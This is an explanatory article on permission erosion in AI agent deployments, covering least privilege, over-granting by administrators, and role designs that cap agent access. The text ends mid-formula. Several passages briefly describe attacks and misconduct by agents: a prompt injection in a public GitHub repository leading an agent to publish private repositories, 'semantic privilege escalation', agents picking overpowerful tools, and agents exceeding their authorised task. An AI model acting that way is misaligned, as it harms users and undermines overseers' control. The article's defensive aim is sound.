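# Permission erosion in AI agent deployments: how narrow roles widen and how to keep them narrow

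## What an agent is permitted to do, and what counts as erosion

Permission erosion is the gradual widening of an AI agent's access beyond what its task needs, through grants that each solved an immediate problem. It works against least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its task requires. In human users' accounts, the same problem is called privilege creep, an older term. TechTarget's dictionary entry *privilege creep* traces it to employees who change jobs, get the access the new job needs and rarely lose what they had before. An agent's job can in effect change when someone adds a line to its instructions, without a formal move to mark the change.

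*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts toward goals a user has specified. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into tool calls, which are requests to other systems, such as to read a file, query a database or restart a server. The other system either carries out the request or refuses it, and such a refusal is called a denial.

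The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries jointly wrote and published in May 2026, lists privileges and tool access among an agent's basic attributes, alongside its goals and model. The people who deploy an agent decide its privileges, so the same model can drive one agent that reads a single mailbox and another that administers a company's servers.

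### The layers of permission

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats a permission as a pair of one operation and one resource. A grant is a decision that confers one or more of these permissions. An agent's effective authority is the set of all operations it can perform on each resource at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Several settings affect this authority, and any of them can change while the others stay the same.

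Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes a role assignment on the Azure cloud as a combination of three of the settings: an identity (who), a role (what) and a scope (where).

The agent identity is the account under which the agent acts. Some agents have their own account. Others use a person's, and can reach only what both the application's approved permissions and that person's own rights allow. If the person holds an administrative role, the agent can reach more data under the same application permissions, according to ad-cloud-sec, a technical blog on Microsoft's cloud. A promotion in the IT department can therefore widen an agent's access. An agent with its own account can also gain access unnoticed through a group, because on Azure a group passes its roles on to every member, including members of nested groups. But in Entra, Microsoft's identity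 service, an agent's account cannot receive the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator.

A role is a named bundle of permissions. Azure's Reader role lets its holder view all resources but change none of them. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for General* shows that the role consists of a single wildcard permission, which covers how resources are set up but not the data stored in them. Microsoft summarizes the Contributor role as letting its holder manage everything except other people's access, and Owner includes that as well. Azure has many narrower roles, but a team that picks only from these three can't let an agent make some changes without letting it make nearly all of them. Assignments also add up. If an agent holds Reader on one group of resources and somebody gives it Contributor on the whole subscription, the Reader assignment stays on the list but no longer has any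 effect, so anyone who checks only that assignment will wrongly conclude that the agent is read-only.

Roles are already a compromise. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of least privilege for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and explains that companies settled for roles because nobody could rebuild a person's access every time the task changed.

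Scope is the set of resources, data and operations to which a permission applies. Azure administrators set the resource part at one of four nested levels, from a single resource up to a management group. A role over a group of resources covers everything in the group, so if a team adds ten servers to the group, the agent gains access to them without any change to its permission settings. Microsoft's *Describe Azure role-based access control* documents this behavior for role holders in general.

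An agent's tools determine which operations it can practically request. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can write. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two tools with read access to that repository. Access widens at this layer when somebody connects another tool, especially one with its own credential, because connecting it adds access without visibly changing the agent's identity, role or scope.

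The last layer is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow one agent action before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the person can answer some prompts with "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, the software then saves an allow-rule, a setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions in the same repository. What the agent can reach has not changed. What has changed is whether anybody looks first. (The word "prompt" also means the written instructions an agent receives. Those are not a permission layer: Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code enforces the rules, and that instructions only shape what the model tries to do.)

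Each of these settings also has a duration. An ordinary Azure role assignment is a standing permission, which lasts until somebody removes it. The alternative is temporary elevation, or just-in-time access, where the system grants extra access for one task or period and then withdraws it automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible work and just-in-time access where the stakes are high.

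### How a read-only agent comes to hold write access

In July 2026, Microsoft described how agent permissions usually erode. A team gives an agent a broad Reader role because that is quick and the first use seems to involve only reading. The workflow then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls the result "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited".

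Two separate things go wrong in this story. The team makes an over-grant, meaning a grant that allows the blocked action and also actions the task does not need. Then nobody revokes the extra permissions. An over-grant that expired the same evening would do limited damage, and a grant that fitted the task exactly could go without review as long as the task stayed the same. Erosion as Microsoft describes it happens when a team over-grants, often to get stalled work moving again, and nobody reviews the grant later.

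Microsoft adds that an agent's combined access can create a problem that no single role assignment would reveal. If an agent can use a company's email, files, ticketing system and code repository, each connection may look harmless on its own, but together they let the agent correlate data across all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. This can happen when four administrators each grant one modest permission, even if none of them makes a mistake.

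Microsoft's account doesn't show how common this is. It calls the Reader story "a common pattern" but gives no figures and names no organisations. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, gives some independent reason to take the missing review seriously. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. It finds mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire. It uses the term "privilege drift" for a permission granted for one purpose that silently broadens to cover another. According to the survey, agents that start each task afresh avoid this problem only because their permissions reset between tasks. This is evidence about what researchers have built, though, and companies may have review procedures that don't appear in research papers.

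### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs 200 cloud resources and uses a monitoring agent to watch them and report faults. Each resource allows five kinds of operation: read, restart, change settings, delete and export. That makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 resource-operation pairs. The agent can read every resource but do nothing else, so it has permission for 200 of those pairs.

The company then asks the agent to restart failed services among 40 of the resources. The agent needs one restart permission for each of the 40, which brings its total to 240 pairs. A role that allowed all five operations on all 200 resources would also let the agent do the restarts, but it would grant 1,000 pairs, 760 more than the enlarged task requires.

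Counting pairs is crude, since reading a server's status and deleting a database each count as one. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting the pairs, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, though they acknowledge that these numbers are arbitrary. The unweighted count is enough to show whether access has grown beyond what the task needs, but it is a poor measure of how serious the excess is.

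### What erosion is not

The terms in this area overlap heavily. The six agencies' guidance uses "privilege compromise" for any agent that gains more access than its function needs, whether through misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements or an inherited role, and "scope creep" for permissions that organisations made too broad at the design stage. These situations need different fixes, and four of them are easy to confuse with erosion.

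A role can be too broad from the first day, which is a design fault rather than erosion. The guidance describes an update agent that installs software patches and has write access across the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. If the monitoring agent had received all 1,000 pairs at launch and still held 1,000 a year later, that would also be a design fault. Distinguishing a design fault from erosion requires a history of the grants, but most measurements of excess access are snapshots. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. The figure shows how widespread surplus access is, but not how much of it was added after launch. Microsoft's account includes both problems, because it describes the original Reader role as broad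 too.

Privilege escalation by an attacker also leaves an account with more access than it should have, but nobody entitled to grant that access chose to do so. In April 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in a role for managing AI agents. The flaw let the role's holder take over far more powerful accounts, SC Media reported. Similarly, an intruder could exploit a flaw in the cloud's permission system to add delete rights to the monitoring agent's account. The agent's pair count would then rise, and no administrator would be able to explain the increase.

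*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "semantic privilege escalation", a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. It exploits no software vulnerability, and a system that checks calls one at a time will not detect it. The survey classes this as an attack, but erosion requires no attacker because the people responsible for the access widen it themselves.

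An agent can also misuse access that it validly holds. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a capable agent, trying to do a good job, exceeds what its instructions authorise through steps that each seem reasonable. It may read more data than the task called for, act on more targets, use a tool for another purpose or schedule follow-up work after a one-off request. None of this changes its permissions. Suppose the monitoring agent holds exactly the 240 pairs it needs, and restarts a healthy database among the 40 resources because a restart clears a warning. Removing surplus access would not have prevented the restart, because the agent had none.

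Wang and colleagues, who sorted 695 publicly reported incidents, also distinguish the two. They classified 261 incidents as "boundary violation", in which the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated in the current task, and 44 as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions for one purpose extended over time into broader activities. An incident can fall under both headings, and the counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they do not show that misuse is six times as common as overextended access.

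Finally, access may grow because someone decided it should. The six agencies recommend doing this through phased deployment, with more access and autonomy at each stage and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to roll back. If the monitoring agent's owner identifies the 40 resources the restarts involve, adds those 40 pairs, records the reason and sets a date to review them, the agent goes from 200 pairs to 240 without erosion. Formally approving all 1,000 pairs for the same restarts would still be an over-grant, even with the approval on record.

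The reviewed expansion can still become unnecessary. Suppose that six months later another system takes over the restarts, but the agent keeps the 40 pairs it no longer needs. Wang and colleagues' overextension category covers a grant that stays available after its original conditions have changed. The example is a borderline case of erosion, because the task shrank while the agent's access stayed the same.

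## Why blocked teams grant more than the task needs

Microsoft describes a team that responds to a missing write permission by granting broad access, but doesn't explain why the team doesn't grant only the missing permission. The best evidence on that choice comes from research on administrators who manage servers for human users, and most of it predates AI agents.

### How system administrators resolve denials

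The main study is *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017). System administrators, or sysadmins, maintain an organisation's servers and control who can use what on them. The study examines a routine part of their job, which is changing a server's settings when it wrongly denies a user access. A correct fix allows that access and still keeps everyone else out.

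Xu and colleagues took cases from online forums and mailing lists where sysadmins discuss access problems. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that in 38.1% of the cases, the fix was insecure because it granted too much access. Many incorrect fixes switched off the protection and opened the file or page to everyone.

*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the figure as a share of changes rather than of cases, and one case can involve several changes. Sysadmins tend to post on forums when they are stuck, so the sample probably leans towards hard problems. The rate across all denials, including those that somebody fixes correctly in a minute, could be much lower.

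Xu and colleagues traced many of the misconfigurations to trial and error. Shen and colleagues give an example from vsftpd, a file-transfer server. A user could not download a video, and the log showed only "Permission denied". The sysadmin tried several fixes, some of which opened access to more users. The actual cause was a setting called deny_file, which blocks files whose names match a pattern. A failed fix can still widen access, and unless the sysadmin undoes it, the extra access remains after the real cause is fixed.

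Xu and colleagues argue that inadequate feedback from software is one fundamental reason sysadmins resort to trial and error. Shen and colleagues report that, in Xu and colleagues' data, 87.0% of sysadmins checked the logs and only 1.6% looked at source code, so few had anywhere else to look when the logs were uninformative. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, with default settings, 14.1% to 64.7% of the places where a program can refuse access produce no log message. Many of the other messages leave out who was refused, what they tried to do or what they tried to reach. PostgreSQL, a database, has 12 kinds of privilege, but many of its messages name only the table. A sysadmin who reads such a message has to guess which privilege is missing, and can be sure of including it only by granting them all.

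Poor messages can waste time as well as weaken security. Researchers who spent several years observing sysadmins wrote in ACM Queue that sysadmins may spend as much as 25% of their time following false leads from unclear messages. Advice from strangers can make matters worse. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a discussion of a denial by the Apache web server in which the most upvoted answer was to disable Apache's access control completely.

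Shen and colleagues also tested whether better log messages lead to better fixes. They built SecLog, a tool that helps developers find missing log messages and add detail to vague ones, and recruited 32 sysadmins to resolve six real-world denials. The groups differed only in the log messages they saw. The sysadmins made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages. The improved messages also cut diagnosis time by 64.2% on average. In the researchers' other user study, 44.0% of fixes were insecure when participants worked without Multiview, a diagnosis tool. That is close to the rate in the forum data, although the researchers chose the problems.

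The SecLog result suggests that sysadmins often grant too much access because they don't know the right fix. But the better messages also made the right fix quicker to find, so the experiment can't distinguish sysadmins who didn't know how to grant less from those who granted too much to save time.

### What carries over to agents

None of these studies involved AI agents. The part that carries over best is the position of the person responding to a refusal, who still has to read it, work out what is missing and change the settings while work waits. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) draws on its authors' experience at several companies, including operators of some of the largest web applications, and describes this process as still manual and often ad hoc.

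The same difficulty arises in the cloud, where many agents run, as well as on single servers. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analyzes about 251,900 Stack Overflow posts on security and privacy from 2008 to 2024, and lists insufficient documentation among the problems. In an article on cloud questions from the same forum, the Internet Society lists authentication and access control as the most common challenge across nearly all uses of the cloud. These posts show what people ask for help with, but not how often they then grant too much access.

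The 38.1% figure does not apply to agents, because in the server cases the user was entitled to the access by definition. When a system refuses an agent, someone first has to decide whether the action was part of the task. If the monitoring agent tries to delete a database, the denial is probably correct, and a team that treats every denial as a permissions fault will grant access the agent should never have.

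The people involved may differ too. A sysadmin who handles someone else's complaint has some distance from the blocked work, while a team that both runs an agent and administers the cloud resources handles its own complaint, and nobody else checks whether the request is too broad. But if a cloud platform's error message identifies the account, the operation and the resource, the team has to guess less than the sysadmin with the vsftpd log. The rate for agents could therefore be higher or lower than 38.1%.

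### Only missing access produces a complaint

Anyone who sets permissions can mistakenly leave out something the task needs or include something it doesn't. Suppose the company with the monitoring agent forgets one of the 40 restart permissions. When that service fails, the system refuses the agent's restart and somebody has to deal with it. If the company instead grants 760 pairs too many, every restart works, so no failure reveals the mistake.

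In *Multiview*, Shen and colleagues note that human users tell sysadmins when a system refuses them but rarely notice or complain about excess access. Xiang and colleagues contrast over-grants with other configuration errors, which show up as crashes or slow performance. An agent's error log won't show excess permissions either, because a permission that the agent never uses produces no errors.

Access can widen over time even if the people in charge have no bias towards broad grants. If a team grants too little as often as it grants too much, denials expose the missing permissions and the team adds them, but nothing exposes the surplus ones, so they stay. After a year of corrections, most of the remaining mistakes are permissions the agent doesn't need, which only a deliberate search would correct.

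The two mistakes also differ in when they cause harm and whom they affect. A denial delays the team immediately. Shen (2022) points out in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* that blocked users need the data to do their jobs, and that the resulting time pressure easily leads sysadmins into mistakes. Xiang and colleagues describe quick workarounds that nobody checks for extra permissions.

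Surplus access does no harm until something else happens, such as an attack or a mistake by the agent, and that may never happen. If it does, the team can take a long time to notice. Xiang and colleagues cite a report that US companies took 206 days on average to detect a data breach. By then the team may have forgotten the grant. The worst of the harm may also fall on people who had no say in it. Xiang and colleagues attribute a 2019 leak of 24 million financial records, among other incidents, to misconfigured access control.

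### What a narrow grant costs the team

A broad grant is usually quicker because somebody has already defined it. The *Multiview* paper gives an example. Alice, a graduate student, volunteers to help with the 2021 applications to her department, but the web server lets only the staff group open the applications folder. The safer fix is to write a new rule that covers only the 2021 folder. Giving her access to the whole applications folder is easier because a rule for it already exists. A sysadmin who misunderstands her position might even add her to the staff group, which would also give her access to everything else staff can see.

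Teams face the same choice with cloud roles. They can assign a built-in role in a few clicks, but they have to write and test a narrow one. For the monitoring agent, the built-in role has 1,000 pairs and the narrow one has 240.

Some invented times show how strong the incentive is. Assigning the broad role takes 0.1 hours. Writing the narrow one takes 3 hours, and there is a 20% chance that the team misses something and faces a further block that costs it 4 hours. The expected costs are:

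- Broad grant: 0.1 hours
- Narrow grant: 3 + (0.2 × 4) = 3.8 hours

The difference is 3.7 hours, so a team that considers only its own time will prefer the broad grant unless it would spend more than that to avoid the added risk. That is less than 18 seconds for each of the 760 surplus pairs.

Teams choose the broad role partly because it protects them against another denial. Even if someone could write the narrow role in 0.1 hours, the expected total time would be 0.9 hours, because the team might be blocked again. Better error messages would not remove the incentive to grant the broad role either. If the whole 3 hours were spent on diagnosis, and that time fell by the 64.2% that Shen and colleagues measured, the narrow grant would still take about 1.9 hours.

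A broad grant can save the team time and still lose the company more time than it saves. Suppose the surplus access adds a 2% chance each year of an incident that would take the company 400 hours of work to handle. The expected loss is 8 hours a year, so in less than six months the company can expect to lose more time than the broad grant saved. But if only a quarter of those 400 hours would fall on the team, its own expected loss is 2 hours a year, and it can expect to come out ahead for almost two years. The team could estimate the risk correctly and still choose the grant that is worse for the company.

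Real teams seldom do this arithmetic, and nobody can estimate the chance of an incident as precisely as 2%. The comparison also omits factors that could reverse the choice, such as an auditor who asks the team to justify every permission. Still, the team doesn't need precise numbers to notice the difference between a few minutes and half a working day.

### Why read-only roles drift towards writing

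These problems arise whenever a system refuses a permission. Teams have a further reason to give monitoring agents write access, because a company usually wants to know about faults so it can fix them. Once the agent finds faults reliably, the repair becomes the slow part. If the agent detects a failed service at 3 a.m. and an engineer restarts it at 8 a.m., users go without it for five hours, and faster detection would hardly help. If people make every repair, someone also has to stay on call, which is part of the work the company hoped to save.

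Teams are likely to propose letting a read-only agent make repairs after it has built up a good record. Months of accurate reports are a fair reason to trust its diagnoses, but they are much weaker evidence that it can safely act on them. Once the agent has permission to restart services, a wrong diagnosis that would previously have wasted an engineer's time can interrupt a healthy database. The read-only record contains no such interruptions because the agent couldn't restart anything.

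When an agent takes on a small new duty, ready-made roles can give it much more access than the duty needs. In Azure, for example, the next general role after Reader is Contributor. Teams also have little reason to narrow the access later. If an agent with write access goes back to reporting, its reports still arrive, so nobody has to change its permissions.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence beyond Microsoft's account that this happens often. The research on sysadmins did not track roles as they changed from read to write access. The argument also doesn't apply to every agent. A company whose agent audits its financial records has good reason never to let the agent alter them, because that would make the audit worth less. Other companies can still save some time by having the agent prepare a repair for a person to approve, although people who face many approval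 prompts may stop reading them closely.

### Why careful teams become less careful

The cost comparison treats each denial as a separate decision. Research on organisations helps explain why a team that handles the first few denials carefully may be less careful with the twentieth.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that each employee personally experienced or expected. According to Beautement and colleagues, an organisation can ask employees for only a limited amount of effort, the "budget" of the title, before compliance falls.

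Applied to agents, the idea implies that a team may refuse to spend 3.7 hours on a narrow role if it has already spent the week on password resets and security forms, even though the role is no harder to write. It also implies that a company can get narrower grants by removing a pointless security task elsewhere. Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is, though, and the interviewees described their own conduct rather than software they had deployed.

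*Comply or die is dead*, which draws on interviews about 126 employees' reasons for not complying with security rules, also identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work. This makes carelessness less likely to be the main cause of over-granting. An engineer who gives the agent too much access may be trying to get the service running again, which is what the company rewards.

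The normalisation of deviance also explains why nobody later sees the broad grant as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA's engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. A team could come to regard surplus permissions in the same way. If the monitoring agent holds all 1,000 pairs for a year without an incident, the team may take this as evidence that the access is safe and copy the same role when it sets up the next agent. But with a 2% annual chance of an incident, the team should expect a quiet year 98% of the time, so one quiet year is very weak evidence that the access is safe.

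The two theories imply different remedies. If the team has run out of patience, it needs an easier way to make narrow grants. If it no longer notices that the access is excessive, an easier process won't help. The team then needs someone, preferably a person who wasn't there when the access grew, to compare that access with what the task requires.

### When loosening is reasonable

Least privilege has costs, so a tighter grant is not always better. People who can't get access often find another way to do their work. strongDM, a security vendor, surveyed 600 technical workers in 2022. Security Magazine's *Technical teams are struggling with access issues that impact productivity and security* reports that almost two-thirds of organisations lost productivity to access problems every day or week, and that 21% waited weeks or months to add a tool to their access system. CPS-VO's *Access Management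 Issues May Create Security Holes* adds that restrictions lead employees to find workarounds and share credentials with co-workers. A vendor has an interest in making access problems look serious, but the risk it describes is real for agents. If a team can't get a restart permission for the monitoring agent, an engineer may connect the agent through a personal administrator account. That could give the agent more access than the broad role would, and the logs would record its actions under the engineer's name.

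EDUCAUSE Review's *Reclaiming the Keys to the Kingdom* studied administrator rights on university staff's computers and found a widespread culture of unnecessary access, but also a few staff who really needed the rights. Some researchers depend on old software that requires them, and others travel far from anyone who could help. EDUCAUSE Review's 2022 follow-up, *End User Admin Rights in Higher Ed*, found that the number of institutions planning a stricter policy had increased, but so had the number planning a weaker one. Some institutions with experience of the problem therefore chose to loosen their rules, though the plans don't show which policy worked better.

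The case for a broad grant is strongest during an emergency. Suppose one of the company's main services is down and nobody knows which permission the agent lacks, so the team gives the agent the broad role for 4 hours. If the expected loss of 8 hours of work a year is spread evenly, 4 hours of surplus access account for about 13 seconds of it. Even if a hurried repair made the risk a hundred times higher, the expected loss would be about 22 minutes, far less than the 3.8 hours for the narrow role. This holds only if the access ends after 4 hours. If the team has to remember to remove it, the emergency grant can easily become a standing permission.

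A broad grant can also make sense while a team is learning what an agent needs, provided the agent works on disposable copies. The team can record which permissions the agent uses and write the narrow role from that record. The case for a broad grant is much weaker on live systems, where some mistakes can't be reversed. Of the 760 surplus pairs in the broad role, 160 are restarts, 200 changes to settings, 200 deletions and 200 exports. A team can usually undo a change to a setting if it kept the old value, but it may not be able to restore a deleted database, and it can't recall data that has left the company.

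The team could therefore loosen the grant less dangerously by letting the agent read and restart all 200 resources but do nothing else. The agent would hold 400 pairs, 160 more than it needs, and would no longer be blocked from restarting a service that somebody forgot to include among the 40. The extra permissions would still carry some risk, because an unnecessary restart can interrupt a healthy service. But the team would get much of the broad role's protection against further blocks without letting the agent delete or export anything.

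## Designing a role that can grow from reading to writing

A team that deploys a monitoring agent can usually foresee that someone will want it to make repairs. If the team decides at the start how the agent will get write access, it can define a narrow role without the pressure of an outage.

### An account, an owner and a purpose

The team first has to choose the agent's account. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents and their roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and someone should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running.

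Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, gives an agent its own identity when the developer publishes it. Until then, according to Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks*, the agent shares one identity with all the other unpublished agents in its project, so the developer sets permissions once for all of them. With its own identity, a published agent that an attacker takes over doesn't give the attacker control of the others. But the new identity has none of the shared one's roles, so the team must assign roles again on every database, storage account and key store the agent uses. This is tedious, and a team in a hurry may copy every role across, but it is also a good time to drop roles that only the other agents needed.

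Using a person's delegated permissions can be narrower than giving an agent a dedicated account. Microsoft advises this for agents that work interactively for a person, so that the user's limits also apply to the agent. A monitoring agent that runs all night has no such user and needs its own account.

Without a written purpose statement, nobody can tell whether an agent has more access than its task needs. The statement doesn't block anything itself, but if it reads "watch 200 resources and report faults", a later request for restart permissions is plainly a change of purpose, and the named owner has to agree to it.

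### Roles built around tasks

Microsoft advises building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or the organisation chart. One reason is that the same action can be appropriate in one task and excessive in another. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the packaged skills that people add to agents, describes a skill that collects details of the user's computer and sends them to an outside address, which is legitimate if the user asked for such a report but not if the task didn't require it.

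*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measured how much access can be removed from a role by fitting its permissions to the task. The test used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access it would have had with all 15. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the figure to 84.4%.

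However, the predicted roles left 21% of tasks missing at least one permission they needed. The measure also counts wrongly withheld permissions as access removed, so these mistakes account for some of the improvement. People who know the systems might write better task roles than the model predicted, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Limits on resources, data and operations

A role needs limits on where it applies, which data it covers and which operations it allows. Restricting one of these doesn't restrict the others. Suppose the company limits the monitoring agent to the 40 resources whose services it may restart, but allows all five operations on them. The role would contain 200 resource-operation pairs, as many as the read role, and 40 of them would permit deletion.

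Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A fine-grained access token limited to reading that public repository would have stopped the attack. But if the user's next task is to fix a failing build, the agent needs write access, so the user has to issue a different token.

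On Azure, an administrator can assign a restart role separately on each of the 40 resources or once on a group that contains them. Separate assignments never widen by themselves, but someone has to add another whenever the company launches a service the agent should restart. A group assignment takes one step, but it also covers everything else in the group, including resources added later. Reserving a group for services the agent may restart avoids most of this problem, provided that the people who add resources to it know the agent will be able to restart them.

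Limits on data are harder to apply. Microsoft suggests setting them by collection, label or sensitivity, which works only if somebody has labelled the data correctly.

### A fixed list of tools

The six agencies recommend limiting an agent to an approved list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly checks. The agent then can't choose an unnecessarily powerful tool that isn't on the list. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

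Accepting every available tool has also become riskier. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools in which the share of usage involving tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

A tool list and a cloud permission are separate controls. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a commercial product that monitors and repairs cloud systems much as the invented agent does, can also connect to Google Cloud. Microsoft says these connections start with read access, and that switching one to write doesn't give the agent any more permissions in Google Cloud. An administrator there still has to grant them. Likewise, if a team removes a delete tool but leaves the delete permission on the account, another tool that uses the same credential can still delete things.

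Administrators on AWS, Amazon's cloud, can close part of that gap with an access policy that distinguishes requests arriving through Amazon's own server for agent tools from direct requests. A company could then block deletions that come through that server while still allowing direct ones. Somebody has to maintain these rules and lists, and the agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated list can let an agent run commands nobody meant to allow.

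### A ceiling on later grants

A blocked team can undo these limits if it controls them. Someone outside the team should therefore control the permission ceiling, which limits what any later grant can confer. On AWS, an administrator can attach a permissions boundary to an account, which can then generally do only what both its own permissions and the boundary allow. Parkinson and colleagues compare their proposed design for agents to these boundaries. The agent's owner would set a limit on how much access ordinary requests could add, and the organisation's security staff would set a ceiling that no approval from the owner could override. Parkinson and colleagues haven't yet tested the design with real agents.

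For the monitoring agent, the company could set the ceiling at 400 pairs, which covers reading and restarting all 200 resources. If the team then assigned the broad role of 1,000 pairs during an outage, the agent would gain only the permissions within the ceiling. It would have 160 surplus permissions, all for restarts, instead of 760 that include deletions and exports.

The ceiling must also limit the agent's own ability to change or grant permissions. The six agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that authority should shrink as one agent passes work to another, and that "meta-permissions" may have to limit what a delegating agent can grant.

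Ceilings interfere little with legitimate work when they exclude operations that the agent never needs. Banning combinations of permissions interferes more. The evaluation with the fictional company also tested such bans, derived from the company's written policy. When the task-reading model was bypassed, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' access but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. When the model was working, the bans added no measurable benefit. The paper concludes that such bans need finer-grained permissions and that the system should check them while the agent works, rather than before it starts.

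### Reading, proposing and executing

Before an agent is allowed to make changes itself, it can propose them for someone else to approve. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making repairs, with additional approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. The six agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

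Azure SRE Agent can work this way. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair plan but can't execute it. After an administrator approves the plan, the agent carries it out. A team can also choose an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval each time.

The account that executes the plan matters as much as the approval. At the product's Reader level, the agent has no permission to restart a service, so it asks to borrow an administrator's rights. Microsoft notes that in a "deep investigation" one authorisation covers every operation in that task. An administrator who approves a restart may have lent the agent far wider rights than a 40-pair restart role would grant. The borrowed rights end with the task, though, while the restart role would remain until somebody removed it.

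At launch, the company writes two roles for the monitoring agent: a read role with 200 pairs, which it assigns, and a restart role with 40, which it keeps in reserve. It doesn't write a role for changing settings, deleting or exporting. The agent then files restart proposals as tickets. This requires write access to the ticket queue, which is not one of the 200 resources, so the count stays at 200. When the owner is satisfied with the proposals, the team assigns the restart role and the count rises to 240.

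Separate roles are also easier to revoke. If another system later takes over the restarts, the team can remove the restart role without affecting the reports. With a single broad role, the team would have to work out which permissions the reports need, and might leave the role unchanged to avoid breaking them.

The company should also ask whether the agent needs to make the repair. The six agencies advise considering simpler options for repetitive tasks. An ordinary script can restart a service whenever a health check fails, and it won't follow instructions planted in a log. The agent is more useful for working out why the service failed.

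### What a read-only label leaves open

Even the 200-pair read role needs a closer look, because vendors use "read-only" loosely. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes the Reader level as suited to read-only diagnostics. But agents at either level also get the Monitoring Contributor role across the whole subscription, which lets them close alerts and change monitoring settings. An agent that deals with an alert should be able to close it, but if it misjudges a fault, it could also close the alert that would have brought an engineer.

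Reading can be dangerous even when the agent can't change anything. The evaluation with the fictional company put reading databases in the highest of its three risk tiers. Azure SRE Agent's standard roles let it query logs. If an application has written a password into a log, the agent can read it, and using the password gives access to another account's rights. Those rights might include deletion, even though the agent's own role would still show only read permissions.

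Some tools labeled read-only can also change data. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's author mark it as read-only. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the software running the agent may then approve calls to the tool without asking anyone. Suppose an author marks a database lookup tool as read-only, but the tool sends the database any statement the agent writes. A statement that deletes records could then run without a person seeing it.

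The labels are too patchy to rely on alone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) collected them from 98,291 MCP tools and found that 39.9% had the same combination, which includes "read-only" and "non-destructive". Only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the figures don't show whether the labels are accurate. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no safety labels at all. Connecting the tool through a read-only database account gives a team better protection, because the database will refuse the deletion however the tool is labelled.

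### Permissions that combine across agents

Microsoft warned that modest permissions in several systems can add up to more than anyone approved. Researchers have not solved this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregated access as one of the two main gaps. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that checking single tool calls was manageable in its experiments, but that dealing with plausible actions that become unsafe in combination was difficult.

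The problem grows when a company runs several agents, because an agent that lacks a permission may be able to influence one that has it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such cases. He arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments and gives any two resources a distance:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

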